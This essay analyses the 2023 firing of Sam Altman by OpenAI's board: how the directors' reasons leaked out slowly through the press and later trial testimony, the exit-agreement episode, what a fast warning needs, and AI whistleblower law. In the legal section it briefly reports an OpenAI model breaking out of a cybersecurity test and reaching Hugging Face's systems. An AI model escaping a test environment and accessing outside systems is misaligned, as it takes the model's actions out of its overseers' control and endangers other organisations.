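Zvi also objects that protecting Murati was no reason to keep the explanation from Murati herself. In Hagey's account, the directors did not tell Murati why they had fired Altman. But texts released at the trial show that she wrote to Altman about the directors in the early hours of Monday 20 November, "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So if the directors withheld their reasons from her at first, they had shared them by Sunday night.

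Later that Monday, Murati's name was at the top of a letter complaining that the directors had never backed up their allegations with written evidence. This could have been true, because they may have explained their reasons to her only in conversation. But several hundred people signed below her name without knowing that she had heard the board's case and had supplied a good part of it.

In her deposition, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive". She said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". She also said Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor in the firing.

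That remark comes from a director who had fired a chief executive without securing the support of the person she planned to replace him with. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related", and Robertson and Lopatto quote her saying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Her complaints about Altman did not mean she had agreed to lead a campaign against him. According to Toner, Murati had even told the directors that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. The directors were waiting for her to do that.

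The protection also continued after it had stopped being useful. Murati turned against the board within days, and the Times named her as a critic in March 2024, but the episode involving the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo did not become public for another year.

### Jobs, money and people who left

Farrow has a harsher view of everyone who kept quiet, and told The Verge that he put their silence down to "a lot of cowardice". He has reported on national security and on sexual assault, where sources risked prosecution or were deeply traumatised, and he thought the people around OpenAI had much less to lose. Many were rich or well known. He said some who had voiced urgent concerns about Altman "just folded like napkins" once they saw he was winning.

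He has a point about the rich ones, but it applies less well to an employee who had unsold shares and, as the Post reported in December 2023, feared retaliation. OpenAI's exit agreements gave people who left a financial reason not to criticise it. Patel also said Altman had invested in so many companies that many people in Silicon Valley had some reason to avoid offending him.

A rough comparison of the four directors who voted for the firing suggests that money explains the order in which they spoke better than it explains how long they waited. Toner and McCauley, who had no equity and, after 22 November, no position at OpenAI, spoke before the other two, but even they took six months to give any specifics. Sutskever, who had a job there until 2024 and a stake that he later valued at about $7 billion, gave his account when a lawsuit required it. D'Angelo, who kept his board seat, did not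 publicly explain his vote.

Leaving OpenAI seems to have freed some people to talk, though the evidence is weak. Fortune (2024) reported Murati's departure in September 2024, and about six months later Hagey published the story of Murati's screenshots. Zvi thinks Murati was presumably one of Hagey's sources, but says he has no private knowledge of this. The timing fits his guess, but Sutskever had sent his evidence to three independent directors in 2023, and any of them could have described it to a reporter. People who leave can talk more safely, but they still need a reason to. Sutskever left OpenAI in the spring of 2024 and testified that he never spoke to Hagey. Dario Amodei had left by the beginning of 2021, and his notes did not become public until April 2026.

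By 2026 more people were willing to criticize Altman to reporters. When Farrow and Marantz began their reporting, sources were "really, really leery" of going on the record about him. By the end, former OpenAI board members were calling him a pathological liar. A prominent investor who had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 complained that nobody had since taken him "out behind the woodshed". Sue Yoon, a former board member, said on the record that he readily came to believe his own shifting sales pitches.

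Patel suggested that the pressure on OpenAI had helped make people more willing to speak. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, was losing researchers to Anthropic and no longer looked certain to win. If so, people spoke out partly because criticising Altman had become less risky. That would explain the timing of what they said, but it is also a reason to be careful with the strongest language, such as "pathological liar", because such judgements are easier to make when others are making them too. The memos were written in 2023, so the later pressure could not have affected their contents.

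### What the court added

Sutskever's testimony is the clearest example of information that came out only under legal compulsion. He had given no detailed public account in nearly two years, and he had more reason than almost anyone to stay silent. Without the lawsuit, Farrow and Marantz would still have published the opening of his memo in April 2026, but his admissions about what he had not checked, which help Altman, probably would not have come out. A reporter working from a leaked memo would have had a strong document but no chance to cross-examine Sutskever.

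The court case also made public records that the people involved had little interest in releasing. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. In them, Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". The texts are good evidence of what Altman was hearing about the directors from inside OpenAI, but weak evidence of what the directors said, because Murati was paraphrasing them to the man they had just fired.

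Much of the rest was already public. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports in its headline something Toner had told a podcast almost two years earlier. The trial put it under oath but added no new information. McCauley's deposition, played the following day, was more useful because she had said so little before. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that she sorted the board's worries into "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the complaints of senior staff. She also said that after the firing the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." If this secondhand account is accurate, the two men were giving employees an explanation when the directors had offered none.

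Shivon Zilis raised a concern that was not among Toner's examples, about a deal OpenAI had been considering with Helion, a nuclear energy company that did not yet have a product. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion. Zilis said the idea "felt super out of left field".

Compulsion was slow as well. Musk first sued at the end of February 2024, and Sutskever did not answer questions until 580 days later.

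### A charge made of small incidents

Even people who heard the accusation often failed to see why it mattered. When Toner's first interview appeared in December 2023, a writer for The Verge's running coverage, *Turmoil at OpenAI* (2023), joked that if that sort of thing got chief executives fired, "everyone in the Fortune 500 would be looking for a new job". Kara Swisher, one of the best-connected reporters in Silicon Valley, had dismissed the directors as a "clod of a board", according to Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. (Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, had taken the board's side from early on and enjoys pointing this out.)

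Farrow thinks the directors' argument was easy to overlook amid the commotion. They believed that small betrayals that kept accumulating were dangerous in a company building AI, even if another company could tolerate them.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a careful essay, assesses Toner's examples one at a time. It finds her claim about ChatGPT true but not clearly a big deal, and its verdict on the Startup Fund is "shrug". It says inaccurate information about safety could be serious, but Toner had given no details. Its verdict on the attempt to remove her is "equivocal". Each of these conclusions was reasonable given what was public in the middle of 2024. But Toner's argument was about all the incidents together, and the essay never assesses that argument because it settles each incident before moving to the next.

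The essay's caution has some merit. Five doubtful stories are not as good as one proven story, especially if the same two people are telling all five. A pattern is only evidence if some of the incidents are well supported on their own, and in 2024 the public had no documents to check any of them against.

The nature of the charge made it hard to report, but that doesn't excuse the directors for saying nothing specific. They could have described one of the incidents in a single sentence, and employees would have understood it at once. Altman told one director that a second wanted a third off the board, though the second had said no such thing.

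Asked at the trial about the board's charge that he was not consistently candid, Altman told jurors, "I do have doubts that was the full reason", according to the Daily Journal. He added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. That request is odd from people who had just decided they could not believe him, though by then they were also being told that the company would collapse without him. His doubt is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, which reports that the lawyers found the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons.

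### Discovery and assembly

To explain the firing, reporters had to uncover facts the public didn't have. They also had to assemble facts already in print, and add enough documents and context for readers to believe them. They did the two at different times.

Reporters uncovered most of the reasons early. Between 1 and 9 December 2023, the New Yorker, the Journal, Bloomberg, the Post and the Times all reported that directors felt Altman had misled them in the effort to remove Toner. Their wording varied. The Journal's sources said he had "left a misleading perception", the New Yorker's source said he was lying, and McCauley had reportedly called the claim about her "absolutely false". All the sources were anonymous, and there may have been only two, according to the essay on Toner's interview.

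By the end of May 2024, the public had heard two of Hagey's six main allegations, the ownership of the fund and the remark about McCauley. It also knew the outline of two more, since Toner had mentioned inaccurate safety information and The New York Times had reported Murati's criticism. In June, the Times reported a fifth, the India test, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. So only the false claim about the lawyers was wholly new when Hagey published it. She did demanding work to fill in the rest, finding out that two of three approvals were missing, which director had heard the remark, and how the screenshots got to the board. Hao's largest discovery was how Murati and Sutskever had each approached the directors. Hao's answer to the central question of why the directors voted to fire Altman was close to what Toner had told the Journal on day 20, that they no longer trusted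 him.

Piecing the reports together was harder than it looks in hindsight. In January 2024, after all five December reports, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) published advice on what company directors could learn from OpenAI and called the reasons for the clash "speculative and vague". Its lawyers were waiting for the WilmerHale findings and were right to be wary of anonymous sources, but they were also specialists writing about this very case. Others had read the reports as entertainment. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman’s Firing* (2023) passed on the Post's story as the latest episode of the "OpenAI soap opera". Someone who wanted the whole case had to go through something like the bibliographies on the website of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, which mix news reports from half a dozen outlets with Altman's own posts.

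At least one person worked out the reasons quickly. Zvi concluded in November 2023 that Altman had lied to directors about each other to force one of them out, and that the story about safety zealots was false. He writes that leaks confirmed most of this within weeks and that Hagey's excerpt later confirmed the rest. That record is impressive, but it is his own account, and he already distrusted Altman. Other intelligent people had the same fragments of information that week and concluded that the dispute was about safety versus speed, a theory that looked at least as well supported. Readers had no good way to tell which theory was right until documents came out.

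The 2026 magazine investigation both uncovered new facts and assembled known ones. Farrow and Marantz discovered that WilmerHale had reported its findings only orally, and they quoted memos that others had only described. But when Klonick and colleagues discussed the article for Lawfare, the introduction praised how it assembled the material, calling it "a cohesive narrative with receipts".

Slow reporting found some of what quick reporting had missed, but more often it convinced people of what quick reporting had already found. Neither kind made the central accusation public within five days.

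### Hindsight and rival companies

One reason to trust the later accounts less is that by 2026 nearly every important witness against Altman had a competing business or a connection to one. Sutskever, Murati and the Amodeis all had their own AI companies. Musk, whose lawsuit produced the testimony, owned xAI and had made an unsolicited $97 billion offer for control of OpenAI the year before, according to Bloomberg Government. OpenAI argued that he was suing to help his own company, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

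Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the words of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, together with criticism from earlier in Altman's career, to attack his credibility. Lopatto (2026), watching McCauley's deposition in court, began to feel that Musk was only reminding the world that Altman was untrustworthy. She thought some of the testimony had nothing to do with whether anyone had made promises to Musk. Musk's lawyers chose which evidence to present against Altman, and they had no reason to include examples of him being frank with people.

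Zilis is an example of how memory can drift. In November 2023 she texted Altman, "I care about you as a person first and foremost", and said she had no idea what was going on. In 2026 she testified that she had had serious concerns about him since the release of ChatGPT. The text and the testimony don't contradict each other, since people can be kind to colleagues they have doubts about. But some of her answers in court differed from her earlier deposition, and she now recalled messages she had previously said she didn't remember, which OpenAI's lawyer called her "long-lost memories".

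The early accounts were no more neutral. In the first week, most of the named sources were Altman's friends, investors and employees, many with money in the pending share sale. The main accusation also did not grow over time. What McCauley and Toner said in their depositions closely matches what anonymous people told The New Yorker on day 14, before Murati or Sutskever had a company to promote. This makes it unlikely that McCauley and Toner invented the charge later, but it does not corroborate their testimony, because they may have been the anonymous sources.

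Hindsight can't have shaped what people wrote before they knew who would win. Murati's list of complaints to Altman, which Field quotes at length, is dated 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release and 413 days before the firing. The list may be the private memo that the Times mentioned in March 2024. Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that Altman told her two seemingly conflicting things at once. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because "I don't want to find out from others".

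What she wrote in 2022 already includes much of what she later said under oath, including the chaos and the feeling that he was undermining her. But in the passages Field quotes, she does not accuse him of lying. She describes him complaining that a team was too slow while admitting that he might not know what was going on, which is poor management but almost the opposite of deceit. By the time of her deposition, she was saying that he had at times deceived her. The episode with the lawyers and GPT-4 Turbo happened in between and could have changed her mind on its own. She may also have been more polite in 2022, when she was writing to her boss.

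## What a warning needs if it must work within days

At the end of March 2025, just after Hagey's excerpt came out, Casey Newton asked readers of Platformer to imagine that the board had published everything it knew when it fired Altman. The blogger asator copied much of what Newton wrote in *Warum wurde Sam Altman 2024 gefeuert?*.

Newton's imaginary announcement is short. It covers the surprise release of ChatGPT, the misreported safety approvals, the India test and Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. It also mentions the executives' complaints and screenshots, and the lie Altman allegedly told Sutskever to try to push out Toner.

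Newton asked, "And what would it have changed?" He thought the directors had "failed to be good stewards of the institution" regardless of their reasons.

An announcement like this would have been a time-critical warning, meaning a disclosure that is useful only if others believe it and act on it before a deadline. In practice the directors had one weekend, even though Altman did not return until Wednesday. Microsoft offered him and his colleagues jobs about 60 hours after the board's announcement, and hundreds of employees signed their letter the same day.

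### Whether the facts would have changed the result

Some of the people who brought Altman back now think they needed to know more. Farrow told The Verge that significant investors had acted on "very partial info", though he said their opinions vary. His interviewer recalled from the magazine article that Thrive Capital's position that weekend was "We went to war". Nadella had tried and failed to learn the reason for the firing.

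A fuller announcement might have mattered most to Nadella. OpenAI and Microsoft shared the Deployment Safety Board, so if the directors had written that Altman reported three approvals when the committee had given one, Nadella could have asked Microsoft's own members. He would then have had to decide whether to build a research group around someone who, according to Microsoft's own information, had misinformed his board about safety. He might still have done it, but he would probably have taken longer than one weekend, and without his offer the employees' threat to leave together would have been much weaker.

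Publicly citing the India test would have worked against the directors, because Microsoft ran it. They needed Nadella's patience, and they would have been accusing his company of ignoring the procedure it shared with OpenAI.

The facts would probably not have been enough. Many employees risked losing the share sale if they sided with the board, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors who took over could question D'Angelo about everything the old board had known, and they still kept Altman after the WilmerHale review.

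The signatures of the two executives who already knew the evidence are harder to explain away. Sutskever had written the memos, and the directors had taken Murati through their reasons by Sunday night, yet both signed the employees' letter on Monday. If the evidence didn't stop the people who had collected it from signing, it is not obvious why it would have stopped an engineer who liked Altman and had shares to sell.

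But Sutskever and Murati signed when the company seemed about to empty out, partly because hundreds of their colleagues had heard no explanation. Giving staff the facts on Friday might not have changed Sutskever's opinion of Altman, which he never withdrew, but fewer of his colleagues might have been threatening to leave by Monday. The new board's decision is also weaker evidence than it seems, because that board was deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive who had returned with the support of nearly all the staff. In November 2023 the question was whether to take back one who had already gone.

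The investors' regrets should also be discounted, because an investor risks very little by saying in 2026 that he would have behaved differently in 2023, and because every item on Newton's list had by then been public for a year without Altman losing his job. A full announcement would probably have slowed and divided the revolt, and might have got the directors an inquiry before Altman's reinstatement instead of after it. It is much less likely to have kept him out for good.

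### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, exactly six months after the firing, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees, which she had seen (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper, 2024). It barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024) copied the central passage onto his blog that day.

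Altman responded within a day, writing on X on Saturday that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. In the post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes, he conceded that the company's exit papers had contained a clause about cancelling equity. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai" and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." By 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, Vox had updated its article to report that OpenAI was changing its exit papers. Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, acknowledged the clause in a message to staff. Someone also leaked that message to Vox, according to Piper's second article, which North County Cruisers reposted.

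Piper published that second article on Wednesday 22 May, using leaked company documents and interviews with unnamed former employees. Business Insider reported that one document, dated 10 April 2023, showed Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Several passages gave the company sweeping power over that equity. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the former head of human resources, had reportedly signed documents with similar provisions, and Lightcap had signed the agreement not to criticise the company. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reported that departing employees had to choose between silence and "what could be millions of dollars they had already earned". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had given some of them only a week to decide.

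On Thursday 23 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Piper's reporting had forced a public admission in one day and a policy change in six.

Altman's signature is awkward for him, but it did not settle what he had known, because chief executives sign many papers without studying each clause. Eleven months later Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of certain company practices and how involved he was in them, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov worked for a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief by 12 former employees in Musk's lawsuit.

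Piper's documents established within a day that a clause existed, but after a year they had not established whether Altman had been honest about it. The directors' charge in November 2023 was also about honesty, so it would have been harder to prove than the clause's existence, even with Piper's speed and documents.

Piper's story was also in the financial interest of OpenAI's employees, who wanted their vested equity to be safe, whereas believing the board in November would have endangered their share sale. And OpenAI could fix the problem easily, by deleting a clause and writing to former staff, without anyone having to leave.

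### What the directors had and what they lacked

The two cases suggest five requirements for a warning that has to work quickly through the press.

| Requirement | The board in November 2023 | Vox in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that a reporter can authenticate quickly | It had them and showed reporters none | Piper had the agreement, then company papers with signatures |
| A named or reachable source | Failed | Former employees talked to her without being named |
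| A specific claim | Failed | A clause could cost people their vested equity |
| Preparation before the event | Failed, except for the vote itself | Piper had seen the agreement before she published |
| Someone able to act | The board could fire Altman but needed others to accept it | Altman could change the policy |

The directors had more documents than most whistleblowers do. They had Sutskever's 52 pages on Altman and the screenshots. But anyone can forge a screenshot of a chat message, so a careful reporter wants a second copy or confirmation from someone in the conversation. Murati and Kwon could have confirmed the story about GPT-4 Turbo in two phone calls, if both had been willing. The exit agreements were easier to check because OpenAI had given similar papers to many people. Among the directors' evidence, the Deployment Safety Board's decisions were the easiest to check in the same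 way, because people at two companies knew about them.

Documents also have to exist in the first place. Farrow told The Verge about an OpenAI director who apparently wanted to vote against the conversion to a for-profit company. The record shows that the director abstained, and a lawyer at the meeting reportedly said that voting against it could "trigger too much scrutiny". OpenAI disputes this. But an insider who expects to need proof later should ask for her objection to be recorded in the minutes, and should write her own dated note if the minutes leave it out.

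**A warning needs a source.** Newton wrote in Platformer that, less than two months before the firing, he had questioned Toner on stage at the Code Conference about her power as a director. So at least one experienced technology reporter knew her and had her email address. When he wrote to her the weekend of the firing, she declined to comment.

Toner could have stayed anonymous at first and still talked to two or three newsrooms on Friday evening, answered their follow-up questions and told them whom else to call. Reporters could have checked her account against other people's, but the directors stayed silent.

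A warning that must work within days needs to make a specific claim. The general accusation against Altman came out in time. *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, written before the news of Microsoft's offer, cited sources who said that some directors "couldn’t oversee the company because they couldn’t believe what Altman was saying". Toner said nearly the same thing on the podcast six months later. The accusation accurately described the directors' view, but employees and investors had no way to check it, and it did not stop the revolt.

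A claim that works within days usually includes a number, a date or a document. By that standard, the directors' best example was the safety approvals, of which three were reported but only one had been given. The invented remark about McCauley was the more serious charge, but it was much easier to dispute than a count of approvals because Altman could say he remembered the conversation differently, as his side did in December.

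A specific claim may still fail without documents. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a right to warn the public about advanced AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He spoke under his own name and had a reputation for courage. But his only specific complaint in the press was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it.

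Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed, and suggested that employees' agreements with OpenAI kept them from saying more. Kokotajlo's account of the test in India seems to have been substantially right, and Hagey later reported much the same thing. But in June 2024 readers had his word against a denial from one of the largest companies in the world.

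The directors planned the vote carefully enough to surprise Altman, but they didn't prepare an explanation that would hold up through the weekend. The need for secrecy doesn't excuse this, because it ended when they told him. They could have called Nadella, Thrive and the senior staff immediately afterward.

But they would have needed a script, perhaps with three examples cleared by a lawyer and an explanation of what would happen to the share sale, which every employee was going to ask about. They would also have needed to agree with Murati beforehand on which of her evidence they could use and whether she would support them. Asking her was risky because she might have refused or told Altman. But they were about to make her chief executive, so if she was going to refuse, it was much better to find out on Thursday than on Sunday.

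A warning needs someone able to act on it. Most insiders who raise an alarm have no authority and need a regulator, a court or a board to act. The directors were unusual because they had the authority and had already used it. They needed Microsoft not to hire Altman, investors not to demand his return, and several hundred employees to keep working while their shares lost value. Each of these groups would have lost something by going along, and the directors offered them nothing in exchange.

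The directors might have done better by asking less of employees. They could have suspended Altman for two weeks while an outside lawyer checked three or four specific claims, and told employees that the share sale would wait for the result. Employees would then have had to decide only whether to wait. The directors would have objected that Altman could use that time to defeat them, and they may have been right, because he could still have called employees while suspended. But his supporters would have had to explain why they couldn't accept a two-week delay, which is harder than explaining why they disliked a firing with no stated cause.

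### What speed costs

A fast warning should be much shorter than the file behind it, and it should leave out whatever the insider has only heard from others. Newton's thought experiment goes too far in this respect. If the board had published everything it had, it would have published Sutskever's third-hand story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Paul Graham denied a version of this when Toner repeated it in 2024, and he could have denied it within an hour in 2023. Altman's allies would then have spent the weekend talking about the false story instead of the three safety approvals. The Reuters story about Q* shows that newspapers can make the same kind of mistake under time pressure.

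A fast warning also gives the accused less chance to answer. Farrow told The Verge that after many hours on the phone with Altman, he left some material out because Altman had made an argument that held up, or because an item could be sensational even if it was true. Altman therefore got a fairer hearing from the magazine than he got from his own board, or would have got from a reporter with a deadline that night. If he had a good explanation for the two missing approvals, an announcement on Friday would have told the public he was a liar before he could give it. Anyone who issues a fast warning can at least put the claim to the accused first, even with an hour's notice, and publish the answer alongside it.

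A short deadline also puts sources at risk. Many people had received similar exit papers, so the leaked ones did not clearly identify one person, but Murati's screenshots would have identified her. With more time, a reporter can often get the same fact from another source and keep the original one out of the story. That weekend, the directors would have had to ask Murati's permission, use different evidence or expose her.

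Finally, a deadline helps people who want to plant a story. The lurid allegations about Altman's private life, which Farrow called "vaporous", had dossiers and private investigators behind them. Farrow had heard prominent executives repeat one as something everybody knew, and he thought the gossip distracted from criticisms supported by evidence.

A dossier like that can appear to meet nearly all the requirements for a fast warning. It looks like a document, its supplier can be reached by phone, and its claims are specific and ready to print. Only authentication exposes it, and that takes time. Piper could authenticate quickly because she was checking a standard company form. A newsroom that cannot check a claim before the deadline should hold it, even though this will sometimes keep a true claim from being published in time.

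### Legal protection in the United States

Employees of American AI companies who take a safety concern to a newspaper still do so largely at their own risk. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, although laws for particular industries and subjects cover some of them. State law may also help, and protection can depend on whether the person goes to the government or the media.

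Congress had not passed a law specifically for AI employees by August 2026. The main proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report violations of law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double back pay. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2025) showed the bill still in committee in June 2026, more than a year after its introduction. That month its sponsors proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes protections.

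The wording about danger matters because many AI risks are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

Several states have gone further than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on the most powerful AI models, but these laws treat whistleblowers differently.

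| State | Protection for people who report AI dangers |
|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to specified recipients |
| New York | The state's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, but its general whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety |
| Illinois | Whistleblower duties for AI companies start on 1 January 2027, including an anonymous internal channel |

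The Illinois rules require monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries to directors. The California statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack (2025), already requires both, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois rules as stronger.

California's law matters most for OpenAI because the company is based there. It protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not list reporters, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

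Under SB 53, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The risk these employees report must also be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But any employee may tell the authorities that a company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by ignoring its published safety framework.

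A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for OpenAI. The rule on proof may matter more, because once a covered employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without such a rule, the motive for a dismissal is hard to establish. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

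Little of this would have helped in November 2023. California's protections do not cover board members who are not employees, which excludes Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Murati was an employee, but complaints about chaos and deception in management fall far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. A test like the one in India might qualify today if the company's published framework required approval first, but the employee would have to report it to the authorities.

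The internal channel might have made more difference, and sooner. Large developers in California must now share anonymous complaints with their directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the complaint. With a channel like that in 2023, safety complaints could have reached the independent directors without Murati meeting Toner privately. But LawAI warns that companies could probably work out who had complained, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.
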